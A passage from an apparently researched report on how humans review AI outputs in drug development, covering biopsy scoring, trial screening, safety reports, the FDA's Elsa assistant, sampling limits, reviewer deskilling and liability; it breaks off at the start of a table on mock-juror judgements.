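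The validation has other limits. The tool replaces a panel, so the most relevant comparison is with another panel, not individual pathologists. In an exploratory analysis, assisted pathologists agreed with the reference panel slightly less than a second panel did, though the difference was within the margin the EMA accepted. The reference is also only expert opinion, and no laboratory test can show whether the panel or the tool was right about a disputed slide. Agreement on inflammation was moderate, with a kappa of about 0.42.

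Pathologists who used the tool agreed with one another almost perfectly, with kappas between 0.906 and 1, while unaided pathologists sometimes agreed on the same slides no better than chance. This consistency is useful, but people who accept the same score will agree whether or not it is correct. The tool may, for instance, consistently err in one direction. Pathologists using it recognised 9.3 percentage points more of the patients with stage 2 or 3 fibrosis than unaided readers did, but correctly excluded 8.6 points fewer of the patients outside those stages. The EMA considered it debatable whether a related weakness at individual stages was real or due to chance.

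The pathologist may be most useful for spotting material that the tool was not developed on. PathAI acknowledged that this includes some kinds of artefact, stain and non-liver tissue. The EMA considered this a fairly minor problem because a qualified pathologist always takes part. That is a reasonable use of a human reviewer, since someone who knows liver tissue should notice when a slide shows something else. However, the kappas don't measure this benefit, because they come from ordinary trial biopsies, which rarely contain such material.

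The qualification applies only to the current, locked version of the tool, and major changes might require a new qualification. The EMA also advises sponsors to check whether a drug's apparent effect differs between slides that the AI scored and rejected slides that people scored. Rejected slides are too rare and unusual to reveal a small bias in the accepted ones, so a sponsor would also need some readings by pathologists who had not seen the tool's scores.

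### Finding patients for trials

Whether a patient qualifies for a trial often depends on details in doctors' notes that a simple database search cannot find. Research staff traditionally read the notes. Language models can now read them first, and two randomised studies have compared this with manual screening.

The better-known study took place at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston. Unlu and colleagues used a language model called RECTIFIER to screen patients for a heart failure trial. They randomly assigned 4,476 patients to AI-assisted or manual screening, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*. RECTIFIER marked patients as eligible or ineligible, and staff briefly reviewed the charts of those it marked eligible. Other staff then telephoned the eligible patients without knowing which method had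 selected them.

AI-assisted screening found 458 eligible patients, compared with 284 for manual screening over the same period. Thirty-five patients in the AI group enrolled, as did 19 in the manual group. HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) gives a hazard ratio of 1.78, meaning that at any given time, patients in the AI group were being found eligible at 1.78 times the rate of those in the manual group.

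The extra patients seem to have been suitable, since about 7.6% of the eligible patients in the AI group enrolled, compared with 6.7% in the manual group. This evidence is indirect because enrolment also depends on whether people want to join. The researchers found no significant differences in race, gender or ethnicity between those enrolled by the two methods, but with only 54 people enrolled, they could have missed quite large differences. Three of the researchers reported recently acquired equity in a company called AIwithCare.

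Staff in this study could remove patients RECTIFIER had wrongly included, but Mass General Brigham does not describe any check of the patients RECTIFIER rejected. The hospital in the earlier example, which reviews only its 400 highest scorers, has the same weakness. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* reports that in a previous test on old records, RECTIFIER's accuracy on 13 entry criteria ranged from 97.9% to 100%, compared with 91.7% to 100% for trained staff. But a small error rate on each criterion can add up when a patient has to meet all of them.

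In a smaller study, reviewing only the AI's positive answers would have missed eligible patients. *Translating evidence into practice* tested an adapted version of TrialGPT, which uses a language model to match patients with trials, on 149 patients. Experts considered 11 of them eligible. TrialGPT found nine of the 11 and wrongly marked three others as eligible. A reviewer who read only those 12 charts could have removed the three mistakes but would not have seen the two missed patients, who were among the 137 that TrialGPT had rejected. Still, manual screening of a subset of 55 patients found only four of the 11 who were eligible.

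In the other randomised study, Parikh, Kolla, Beothy and colleagues had research staff read the existing records of 355 patients with lung or colorectal cancer, with or without the output of an AI model. Staff working alone were 71.1% accurate, while those with the AI output were 76.5% accurate and so made nearly a fifth fewer errors. The AI helped most with tumour biomarkers, cancer stage and response to treatment.

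Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* reports that the AI alone was less accurate than the staff, so the two together did better than either alone. This fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found for tasks that people do better than the AI. But Parikh and colleagues found that automation bias limited the pair's performance in some areas. In others, according to OncoDaily's *Ravi B. Parikh*, staff doubted correct answers from the AI, and the pair did worse than the AI alone. Mendel.ai funded the study but had no role in its design or analysis.

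The staff took about as long with the AI (37.4 minutes per chart) as without it (37.8 minutes), presumably because they still read the record. In Boston the review was short, and the AI-assisted group worked much faster. The studies involved different diseases, criteria and software, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it points to a trade-off that a sponsor would have to consider. A reviewer who reads the whole record can find what the AI missed, but loses most of the time savings.

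The investigator is still accountable for enrolment and can check the eligibility of anyone the software proposes. Nobody is clearly accountable for patients the software does not propose, because trial rules mainly cover participants.

### Processing safety reports

A drug company may receive a report of harm as a telephone note, a letter from a hospital or a scientific article. Staff enter the details into a database, check for duplicates, translate the report if necessary, and assess whether the drug could have caused the harm. The CIOMS report on pharmacovigilance includes eight worked examples of AI in drug safety, which cover data extraction by large language models, duplicate checks, translation and the assessment of causes.

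In data extraction, the AI fills in fields such as the patient's age, the drug, the dose and the dates. A reviewer can check each field against the original report and correct it, since most fields have a right answer on the page. But later steps depend on these fields, so an error the reviewer misses can affect them too. If the AI leaves out the date when a patient's liver values began to rise and the reviewer doesn't notice, the tool that assesses causality never receives that date, and the physician won't see it unless they open the original report.

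Duplicates raise a different problem. Durand (2025), in *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance*, lists duplicates and safety signals (possible new risks of a medicine) among the rare events that need special attention when a company tests an AI system. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool compares 100,000 pairs of reports, of which 100 are true duplicates. The tool catches 95% of the duplicates and wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs:

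- true duplicates flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- other pairs flagged: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999

The tool is right about 99% of all pairs, yet more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong. A reviewer checking the 1,094 flagged pairs will reject nearly all of them, and may start to reject real duplicates too. A single accuracy figure doesn't show these false alarms, or that the two kinds of error have different effects. A missed duplicate makes a reaction look more common than it is. Treating two patients as one removes a real case, which could delay the discovery of a harmful drug.

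Human review of an AI translation depends on whether the reviewer can read the original. A safety physician who cannot read Japanese can judge whether the English version sounds medically sensible, but not whether the AI changed "before" to "after". A bilingual colleague checking a sample would catch such errors, but a second physician who reads only English would not.

The figures CIOMS reports for causality assessment, described earlier, measure the software alone. Durand says evaluations should demonstrate acceptable results "under realistic conditions". If a physician signs each case, those conditions would have to include the physician.

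The CIOMS framework also includes "hyper-care", a stage of closer support and monitoring between a system's launch and its routine use. During this stage, a company could have staff process some reports without the AI and compare the results. The company is responsible for its reports either way, and in the EU its qualified person for pharmacovigilance may have to explain why it stopped making such comparisons.

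### Consent forms, protocols and the FDA's assistant

AI systems also help with the documents that people use to oversee research. A language model can draft a plain-language consent form from a trial protocol. The research team edits the draft, an ethics committee must approve it, and the person who later explains the trial to a participant signs the form. Any of them could catch a mistake, but each may assume that someone else compared the form with the protocol.

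Clinical Leader's *Who Is Responsible When AI Helps Write The Consent Form?* (2026) says that responsibility stays with the clinical team. The article comes from BRANY, which provides ethics review, and notes that regulators have given limited formal guidance. It also raises the question of whether research teams should disclose AI use. Disclosure would give the ethics committee a reason to check more carefully for invented or missing statements, but would not give it more time to do so.

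Research rules list the topics that a consent form must cover, such as the trial's purpose, its foreseeable risks and the right to withdraw. A committee member with a checklist would easily notice if the section on risks were missing. But to notice that the section left out liver damage, the member would have to compare the form with what the sponsor knows about the drug.

A model can also read a protocol before the committee does and point out gaps or contradictions. The committee receives these comments with the protocol and may ignore them. It still decides by vote and answers for the decision as a body. This is fairly safe if members read the protocol anyway, because a useful comment can only add to what they notice. It is riskier if they take a short list of comments as a sign that the protocol is sound. It is easier to test whether the model finds a wrong dose than whether it is right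 that the risks are acceptable, since experienced committees can disagree about that.

In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, an assistant based on a large language model, to help its staff read, write and summarise documents. The agency said that Elsa could summarise adverse events and compare drug labels, and that staff were already using it to speed up reviews of trial protocols. The following month, current and former FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies and misrepresented real ones. One said that anything staff did not have time to double-check was unreliable. The commissioner at the time replied that using Elsa was optional.

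These accounts are anecdotes about an early version. They include no error rate and no evidence that a false statement affected a decision about a drug. The employees had evidently caught the errors they described, which is mildly encouraging, but the number they missed is unknown. An invented study is also one of the easier errors to detect, because a reviewer can search for it. A reviewer would have to return to the original data to discover that a summary had left out one worrying adverse event among hundreds.

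The FDA and its reviewers remain answerable for their decisions, whether or not they use Elsa. The FDA inspects the companies it regulates, and Purolea had to explain its unreviewed documents to the agency. But no equivalent inspector routinely checks how carefully FDA reviewers verify summaries. A company that suspected a reviewer of relying on a wrong summary would probably have to find evidence of this in the agency's written reasons and then dispute the decision.

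### Where does review work best?

The cases only partly support the expectation that human review works best when the AI's output is narrow, there is a reference standard to check it against, and someone has tested the human and the AI together.

| Task | What the reviewer can change | Who answers for the result | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting mutagenic impurities | Any prediction | Company that applies for approval | How often experts changed predictions |
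| Scoring liver biopsies | Scores that differ by two points | Pathologist for the reading; sponsor for the trial | AI alone, pathologists alone, and both together |
| Heart failure screening | Patients the AI included | Investigator | Patients found and enrolled |
| Cancer trial screening | Any answer | Investigator | AI alone, staff alone, and both together |
| Assessing causality in safety reports | Any assessment | Company or sponsor | Software against earlier expert assessments |
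| Drafting consent forms | Any wording | Research team; committee for its approval | No error rates reported |

AIM-NASH meets all three conditions. Its output is four small numbers, a panel supplies the reference scores, and PathAI tested the whole workflow. The result is good, but the reviewers contributed almost nothing to the measured accuracy, since the software alone did about as well. Meeting the conditions showed how well pathologists and the software perform together. If PathAI had published only the figures for assisted pathologists, readers might have credited the improvement to the combination of human judgement and software.

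Predictions of mutagenicity are narrower still, and the Ames test is a better reference standard than a panel's opinion. The experts also change many more of the software's answers than the pathologists did. But Lhasa Limited's figures do not show whether those changes improved the predictions, and the FDA found basic faults in some of the arguments behind them. A narrow output and a good reference standard therefore don't guarantee good review, especially if companies rarely run the Ames test on compounds their experts have cleared.

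Cancer trial screening fits the expectation least well. Staff had to find many kinds of information in long, disorganised records, yet staff and AI together were more accurate than either alone. The staff were better at the task than the AI, and they worked from the patient's record instead of only checking the AI's answer. These advantages may matter more than a narrow output. The pathologists also looked at the original slides, but they were worse than the tool at judging inflammation and ballooning, and the rules mostly kept them from overruling it.

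A reviewer's power to change an answer should therefore depend on what relevant information the reviewer has that the AI lacks. A pathologist who disagrees with AIM-NASH by one point may only be adding noise, but one who recognises that a slide contains no liver tissue should be able to stop the process. A sponsor can give the same pathologist little power over small scoring disagreements and full power to stop the process when a slide is unusable, provided it doesn't then hold the pathologist responsible for both.

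Some parts of reviewing consent forms and protocols have a right answer, even though there is no single right way to write the documents. Researchers could remove one known risk from each of a set of AI-drafted consent forms, give the forms to committee members under normal working conditions, and count how many notice. This would show whether members can spot a missing risk that a participant would want to know about, though not whether a committee was right to approve a trial.

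## Where is the principle hardest to meet?

The pathologists who reviewed AIM-NASH's scores had a slide to examine, four numbers to check and the training to judge both. In other research, an AI system may produce more than anyone can read, or shape a drug years before any regulated decision about it. It may also produce an analysis whose steps nobody watched, and the person reviewing it may no longer do the task by hand.

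### More outputs than anyone can read

In an invented example, an AI system extracts data from 10,000 safety reports, and a person needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 833 hours, or 21 weeks of full-time work for one reviewer. If each check took twenty minutes, the time Dr Marsh needs to read a hospital record, the total would be about 3,333 hours.

A sponsor that can't afford this can check a random sample. If a share p of all outputs is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n outputs contains no errors is about

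(1 − p)ⁿ

If the error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if a reviewer checks 300 outputs and finds no errors, the sponsor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same limit.

| Outputs checked, no errors found | Hours at five minutes each | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) | Errors that could remain among 10,000 |
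|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25 | 1% | About 100 |
| 1,000 | 83 | 0.3% | About 30 |
| 3,000 | 250 | 0.1% | About 10 |

These limits hold only if the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If the reviewer catches only half, finding no errors in a sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is below about 2%. Doctors in several experiments caught fewer than half. A random sample can also miss errors that cluster. If one trial site supplied 50 of the reports and the AI got all 50 wrong, a sample of 300 would include none of them about one time in five. Sampling each site separately would fix this but would require a larger total sample.

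A laboratory at the Mayo Clinic already samples in this way. It uses AI to look for leukaemia cells that remain in patients' samples after treatment (Seheult, Otteson and colleagues, 2025, *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach*). Technologists review every case. They can look closely at the cells that the AI flags, but a leukaemia cell that it missed could be anywhere among the normal ones. An expert therefore rechecks 14 randomly chosen negative cases a month, or 84 of about 444 every six months. If more than one is wrong, the laboratory investigates. Passing the test gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of the negative results are correct, so up to about 22 cases could still be missed in each half-year.

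The Mayo laboratory reviews each case and also samples. A sponsor that only samples can say that a named person judged the system's error rate to be acceptable, but not that a person decided each case, because nobody has seen 9,700 of the 10,000 outputs. Accepting the error rate is still a decision someone can answer for, much as the EU's Qualified Person answers for batches while relying on a quality system. Sampling alone suits data extraction better than medical decisions about trial participants, for which good clinical practice makes a physician responsible.

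Another way to save time is to have the AI pass difficult cases to a person. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes this for AI systems that talk to patients without a clinician present in each conversation, and stresses checking whether the system recognises cases that require a human. A system that is confidently wrong will not pass the case on. The sponsor would therefore have to sample the cases that the AI kept, and the limits of sampling would apply again.

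### Early choices without a signature

Guadalupe Hayes-Mota, who directs bioethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, argued in May 2026 that AI already shapes some of the largest decisions in drug development without anyone clearly answering for them. Hayes-Mota, in *AI And Drug Development Decisions*, names three:

- which biological target a drug should act on
- which chemical compounds to make and test
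- which patients a trial should enrol

These choices affect everything that follows. A model trained mostly on genetic data from people of European ancestry might rank a target highly, and its confidence score would not reveal that limitation. Researchers would later test the resulting drug thoroughly in animals and people, but not the targets and compounds that the company had dropped.

According to Hayes-Mota, responsibility for an AI-selected target is passed in a circle. The chief data officer refers the question to the chief scientific officer, who points to the model's developers, who reply that they built a tool and that scientists make the decisions. Hayes-Mota offers no survey showing how common this is, and understates how much people are involved. In the essay's own example, a model ranks 40,000 compounds, and a team of chemists then reviews three finalists and can reject them.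 Patient selection also differs from the choice of targets and compounds, because an ethics committee has to approve the trial's entry criteria. But the committee may never see the AI analysis behind them.

Hayes-Mota proposes that a specific person review and sign off each AI-assisted decision on the critical path, the steps that determine whether and when a drug reaches patients. The company would also document each model's data, design and testing, check the model for bias, and track how often people override it.

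One objection is that review would take too long. If every compound in the ranking counted as a decision, 40,000 reviews at five minutes each would take 3,333 hours, and the model might produce a new ranking the following week. The proposal is practical only if a "decision" means something larger, such as committing a budget to one target or dropping the alternatives. A company would have to define the term in advance, or its staff could avoid signing by calling every choice preliminary.

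A signature could also suggest more certainty than anyone has. Most drug candidates fail, often for reasons nobody could have known when choosing the target. If a scientist signs a form that gives a target a score of 0.93, a reader may assume somebody verified the score, which would take years of experiments. If the drug then fails, the form makes it easy to blame the scientist who signed it, even if the dose or the trial design was at fault.

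The signer can avoid most of this by certifying what the company knew and did, without vouching for the target. The signer could write, "I chose this target from the model's top five. The training data came mainly from people of European ancestry. We checked the result in two other populations, and it was weaker in one." That statement remains true whether or not the drug works. But GxP rules do not cover these early choices, so no inspector would routinely read it. Hayes-Mota expects regulators eventually to require disclosure, but until they do, the honesty of the record depends on the company.

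### Reasoning the reviewer cannot reconstruct

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may be unable to work out why a model gave its answer. SHAP, one of the best-known methods that try to explain an output afterwards, estimates how much each input raised or lowered the result. For the liver failure, it might show that the paracetamol dose contributed most to the mark "unrelated". The physician would still not know whether the model gave the dose so much weight for a sound medical reason.

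Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), four FDA scientists, review the problem for drug safety in *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?* They report that an AI system's explanations can increase clinicians' trust and confidence in a diagnosis, but often make the system more mentally demanding to use and may not match how experts in the field reason. More trust doesn't help if the explanation is only a plausible hypothesis, as CIOMS warns.

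The best response is to check the output against the evidence rather than rely on the explanation. Wu and colleagues call a task "computable" if it has clearly defined inputs and outputs, traceable steps, and reliable criteria for judging the result. Checking whether a safety report contains the required fields meets this standard. The reviewer can see that the patient's age is missing without knowing how the software detected this.

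Causality assessment, which means deciding whether a drug caused a particular patient's reaction, does not meet the standard. Wu and colleagues cite research in which human assessors fully agreed on a yes-or-no classification in only about 61% of cases. A physician reviewing a model's assessment therefore often has no undisputed answer to compare it with, and often has no account of the model's reasoning either. In a pilot on a single series of cases, Wu and colleagues also found signs that a language model was too confident. It treated some ambiguous cases as assessable when human reviewers had concluded they could not judge them reliably.

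Companies can also use simpler models for narrow tasks, because they are easier to test and fail more predictably. Wu and colleagues compared a small model trained to find safety information in FDA reports with a general-purpose language model, Llama-4. The small model scored 0.54 and Llama-4 scored 0.42 on a measure that rewards finding the right passages and penalises wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. Llama-4 was not trained for the task and is no longer a leading model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best current systems. Neither model is accurate enough to replace reading the original report.

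Llama-4 also invented positions for some of the passages it extracted. Such errors would undermine the links from draft to hospital record that could otherwise help Marsh. A reviewer who follows a wrong link will notice the mismatch, but one who only checks that every statement has a link will not.

### Agents that hand over finished work

An AI agent can search a database, choose which results to use, run an analysis and write the report by itself. The person who approves the report never saw many of the choices behind it. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes a chemistry agent that was checking whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile system. The agent made a small mistake and kept going. Mukherjee is concerned that a wrong answer can affect which tools an agent uses next and what evidence it considers.

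Small error rates add up over many steps. Suppose that an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and that the steps are independent:

- over 20 steps, the chance of no error at all is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%
- over 100 steps, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%

These figures may be too pessimistic, because real agents can notice and correct their own mistakes, and some mistakes don't affect the result. But later steps that rely on the same wrong fact may all agree with one another, which makes the finished report look well supported.

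Companies are already marketing AI agents for running clinical trials. In *TCS Brings Audit-Ready Agentic AI to Global Drug Development*, Robinson (2026) interviewed Rachna Malik of the technology company TCS about AgentHub, a platform meant to help drug companies expand their use of AI across clinical operations. TCS sells the platform, so the interview shows that such products exist but is weak evidence of how well they work. The headline's claim of "audit-ready" AI is also modest, since a complete log does not mean that anyone read it before approving the result.

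The problem is worse when several organisations are involved. In a decentralised trial, people participate partly from home, so a wearable device, a software company, a visiting nurse and the trial site may all handle the same person's data. Citeline's *AI And The ‘Diffusion’ Of Responsibilities In Decentralized Trials* reports experts' view that AI can spread responsibility across so many people and technologies that outcomes become hard to trace to anyone's actions. The experts think current guidelines point in the right direction but are not specific enough about this.

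A record that follows the work from start to finish would help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls this "decision–action lineage". It runs from the source data through each inference and recommendation to the final action and its effect, with a separate entry whenever one agent hands work to another. Wu and colleagues favour a compatible design for drug safety, in which a language model coordinates smaller tools and the system logs each tool's output for inspection.

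The other measure is to stop the agent at chosen points until a person approves. A sponsor could require approval before an agent excludes data, contacts a participant or passes a timeline of events to the agent that drafts the assessment. In Marsh's case, a physician who compared the timeline with the hospital record would have had a good chance of noticing the missing liver values, because the drafting agent's fluent prose would not yet have obscured the dates. The software should enforce these stops. Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish controlling what data an agent may see from controlling what it may do. An agent that is allowed to read the trial database does not need permission to delete results from it.

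Neither logging an agent's steps nor pausing it for human review removes the volume problem. If each case produces a log of 200 entries and a reviewer spends thirty seconds on each, one case takes an hour and forty minutes. Pausing at a few well-chosen steps takes much less time, but somebody has to know in advance which steps matter. That is harder when an agent plans its own steps, because it may make an important choice where nobody expected one.

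### Reviewers who are out of practice

A reviewer's signature is valuable because the reviewer could have done the task. Someone who only approves an AI's work may gradually lose that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked possible growths on the screen, and the centres used it only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

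The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before they began using the AI and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

The study was observational, so something other than AI could have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the association with AI, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that other differences between the patients may remain. Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion* adds that seasonal changes or longer-term trends could explain the result. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors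 may have kept their skill but looked less carefully on days without AI, after three months of waiting for a marker to appear.

A more recent study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The outcome this time was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

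| Examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more with AI, and neither group did significantly worse once it was removed. The Norwegian study was prospective and larger, so it should count for at least as much as the Polish one, but it was still too small to settle the matter. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Some evidence even suggests that AI can help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, though it included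 only six doctors.

None of these studies tested people who judge safety reports or trial data. Spotting a growth on video is a different skill from working out what damaged someone's liver. The doctors also kept performing colonoscopies, whereas a safety physician might stop writing assessments. CIOMS expects AI to make some drug-safety jobs obsolete and to leave a smaller, less experienced workforce, much as moving the work abroad has done. A company could therefore run short of qualified reviewers even if its existing staff forgot nothing, because new staff would never have learned the task by doing it.

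A sensible precaution is to have every reviewer do some cases without AI, with someone checking the results. The sponsor could also use these cases as an independent comparison for its AI system. If the AI is usually more accurate, withholding it from real cases could harm participants, so the reviewer could record a full assessment first and then see the AI's answer before anything becomes final. Nobody knows how many such cases a safety physician needs to stay competent. Each one also takes as long as before the company bought the AI, so managers will be tempted to cut them first.

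### When the AI is the better judge

In the Mayo laboratory's validation study, skilled human review raised the AI's agreement with the standard manual analysis from 90.4% to 97.5% of 240 samples. This comparison somewhat favours the reviewers, because the standard was also a human analysis. In one sample, experts found 418,567 abnormal cells from mantle cell lymphoma. The AI had been trained to recognise only chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, and it classed 400,080 of them as normal. A genetic test confirmed the lymphoma.

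When the AI is reliably more accurate than the reviewer, it is harder to justify reviewing every case, since the review can add more errors than it removes. Even then, some useful work remains for people:

- They can recognise a case that the system was not built for, such as the lymphoma.
- They can decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed reaction, which depends on values as well as accuracy.
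- They can conclude that the evidence is too poor for any answer, which the language model in Wu and colleagues' pilot was too slow to do.
- They can notice that a system is getting worse. CIOMS recommends monitoring after launch even for a system that outperformed people in testing.

Only some of this requires a person to look at every case. An automatic check can often flag unusual inputs, as one does at the Mayo laboratory, and a committee can set the balance between false alarms and missed reactions once for the whole trial. The named person could then sign for using the system on a defined group of cases, and for stopping it if its performance fell. This is more honest than signing thousands of individual judgements they would be unwise to change.

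Where a rule requires a physician's judgement on each case, a company cannot replace it with a general approval, however accurate the AI is. The company also has to show that the AI is more accurate. This is possible for mutagenic impurities, because the Ames test provides a reference, but much harder for causality, where the only reference is other experts' opinions.

### A sign-off record for one decision

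For decisions that need an individual judgement, a fuller record would make the signature more informative. The example below returns to the participant with liver failure, but Marsh now has enough time and the power to hold the case. All details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Did the study drug cause this participant's liver failure? |
| Model and version | Drafting model 4.2, with the instructions approved on 3 March; a separate extraction tool, version 2.1, supplied the dates |
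| Evidence seen | Full hospital record, laboratory results and the investigator's report; biopsy result not yet available |
| Judgement before seeing the AI's answer | "Related": liver values rose two days before the first dose of paracetamol |
| AI's answer | "Unrelated": attributed to paracetamol |
| Final decision and reasons | "Related". Rejected the draft because it omitted the early liver values, which paracetamol cannot explain |
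| Time spent | 24 minutes, including 17 before opening the draft |
| Authority to stop | Could hold the case, request more information and suspend the tool for this trial; reported the omission to the tool's owner |
| Signature | Dr Marsh, safety physician, responsible for the causality assessment |

The software should fill in the model version and the times. It should also lock the reviewer's first judgement before it displays the AI's draft, because a reviewer in a hurry could otherwise read the AI's answer and record it as their own opinion. Marsh should write the reasons without the AI's help. The AI could defend its own answer or, if asked, the opposite one, so an inspector could not learn Marsh's reasoning from an explanation the AI drafted.

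Reviewers need to record their reasons for accepting a draft as much as for rejecting one. For example, "Liver values were normal until the third day of paracetamol" shows that the reviewer checked the most important fact, but "Agree with draft" does not.

The records become more useful when someone compares them. In O'Connell's *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape*, the consultant Brice Dreamer suggests that managers look into a sudden drop in review time or a correction rate that falls to zero. Either could mean that the AI has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking. The sponsor could begin to tell which if it had a record of reviewers' first judgements, made before they saw the AI's answers. If those judgements increasingly matched the AI's answers, the AI may have improved. If they still differed but reviewers always switched to the AI's answer, the sponsor would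 need to find out which answers were right.

People can falsify these entries or fill them in mechanically, and a timer cannot show whether someone was reading or had left a window open. At three minutes each, 10,000 records would also add 500 hours to the 833 needed for the review. A sponsor would do better to keep the full record for decisions that need one person's judgement. For the rest, it could keep one record per batch, with the name of the person who accepted the sample and the number of outputs that nobody read.

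## Who is blamed when an approved decision causes harm?

A full sign-off record can protect a careful reviewer, but it also makes that reviewer the easiest person to identify when something goes wrong. Blame tends to fall on the last person who handled the decision. Compensation for an injured participant usually comes from someone else, such as an employer, an insurer or, under new EU rules, possibly the company that made the software.

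### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator barely controlled. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system. This can happen without anyone planning it, as a result of how engineers built the system and how journalists cover the accident.

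One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off the flow of water, and the reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators judged it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

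The plant's managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Within two weeks of the accident, though, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. She objects that the public focused only on them, although designers, managers and regulators had determined what the operators could see and do. Her two main cases, this accident and a 2009 air crash, cannot show how often this happens.

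Dr Marsh is in a similar position to the operators. The draft left out the dates that mattered, just as the control room did not show the water level, and Marsh took the last step before the harm. The assessment has Marsh's name on it, but not the name of the manager who wanted thirty drafts by four o'clock.

### Accept or override

In *Clinician in the loop*, published in the medical journal *BMJ* in May 2026, Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that having clinicians review AI outputs shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors. They note that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend such review. In their view, this recommendation assumes that doctors with very little time can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex systems.

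Their example is a doctor who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees what looks like a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they have to reassure the patient and justify the decision in writing. If the tool then turns out to be right, the cancer goes untreated for longer and the doctor may be liable for the delay.

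Overriding the AI's warning is probably legally riskier than following it. A doctor can easily defend an unnecessary biopsy as caution, but an override leaves written proof that the doctor received a correct warning and dismissed it. "Shifts" may not be the right word, because doctors were liable for missed cancers long before they used AI. AI adds the burden of having to explain each disagreement with it.

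HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) summarises a June viewpoint in *The Lancet* by Abulibdeh and colleagues, who also consider this kind of oversight more symbolic than protective. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) observes that much of the governance of medical AI still falls to the individual provider after regulators and hospitals have done their part.

Even Hardian Health, a consultancy that works for manufacturers, agrees with much of this. Its *Clinician in the AI Loop* calls the clinician a "crutch" that lets manufacturers move risk from their products to their users. Manufacturers often leave it unclear whether the clinician should rely on the output or judge the case independently first, and a clinician who guesses wrong may be liable. Hardian Health wants manufacturers to gather enough evidence to tell clinicians they can rely on the output. The consultancy would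 presumably earn fees for helping, but its proposal is a good test of a vendor's confidence, because a vendor that sells a causality tool "for review only" is telling the sponsor not to depend on it.

According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Parsons and Rodman accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They argue that individual clinicians must still answer for treatment decisions, because AI cannot accept risk or take responsibility for an outcome, however accurate it becomes. Their view is compatible with much of the *BMJ* argument, because a doctor can answer for the decision to skip a biopsy without guaranteeing that the software works.

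### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

A 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI* by Michael Bernstein and colleagues measured the legal risk of disagreeing with AI. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)*, by Cheng and Shroff (2025), reports that the researchers asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who was being sued. In one scenario, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, lung cancer. The mock jurors were asked only whether the radiologist had met their duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient.

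| What the mock jurors read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
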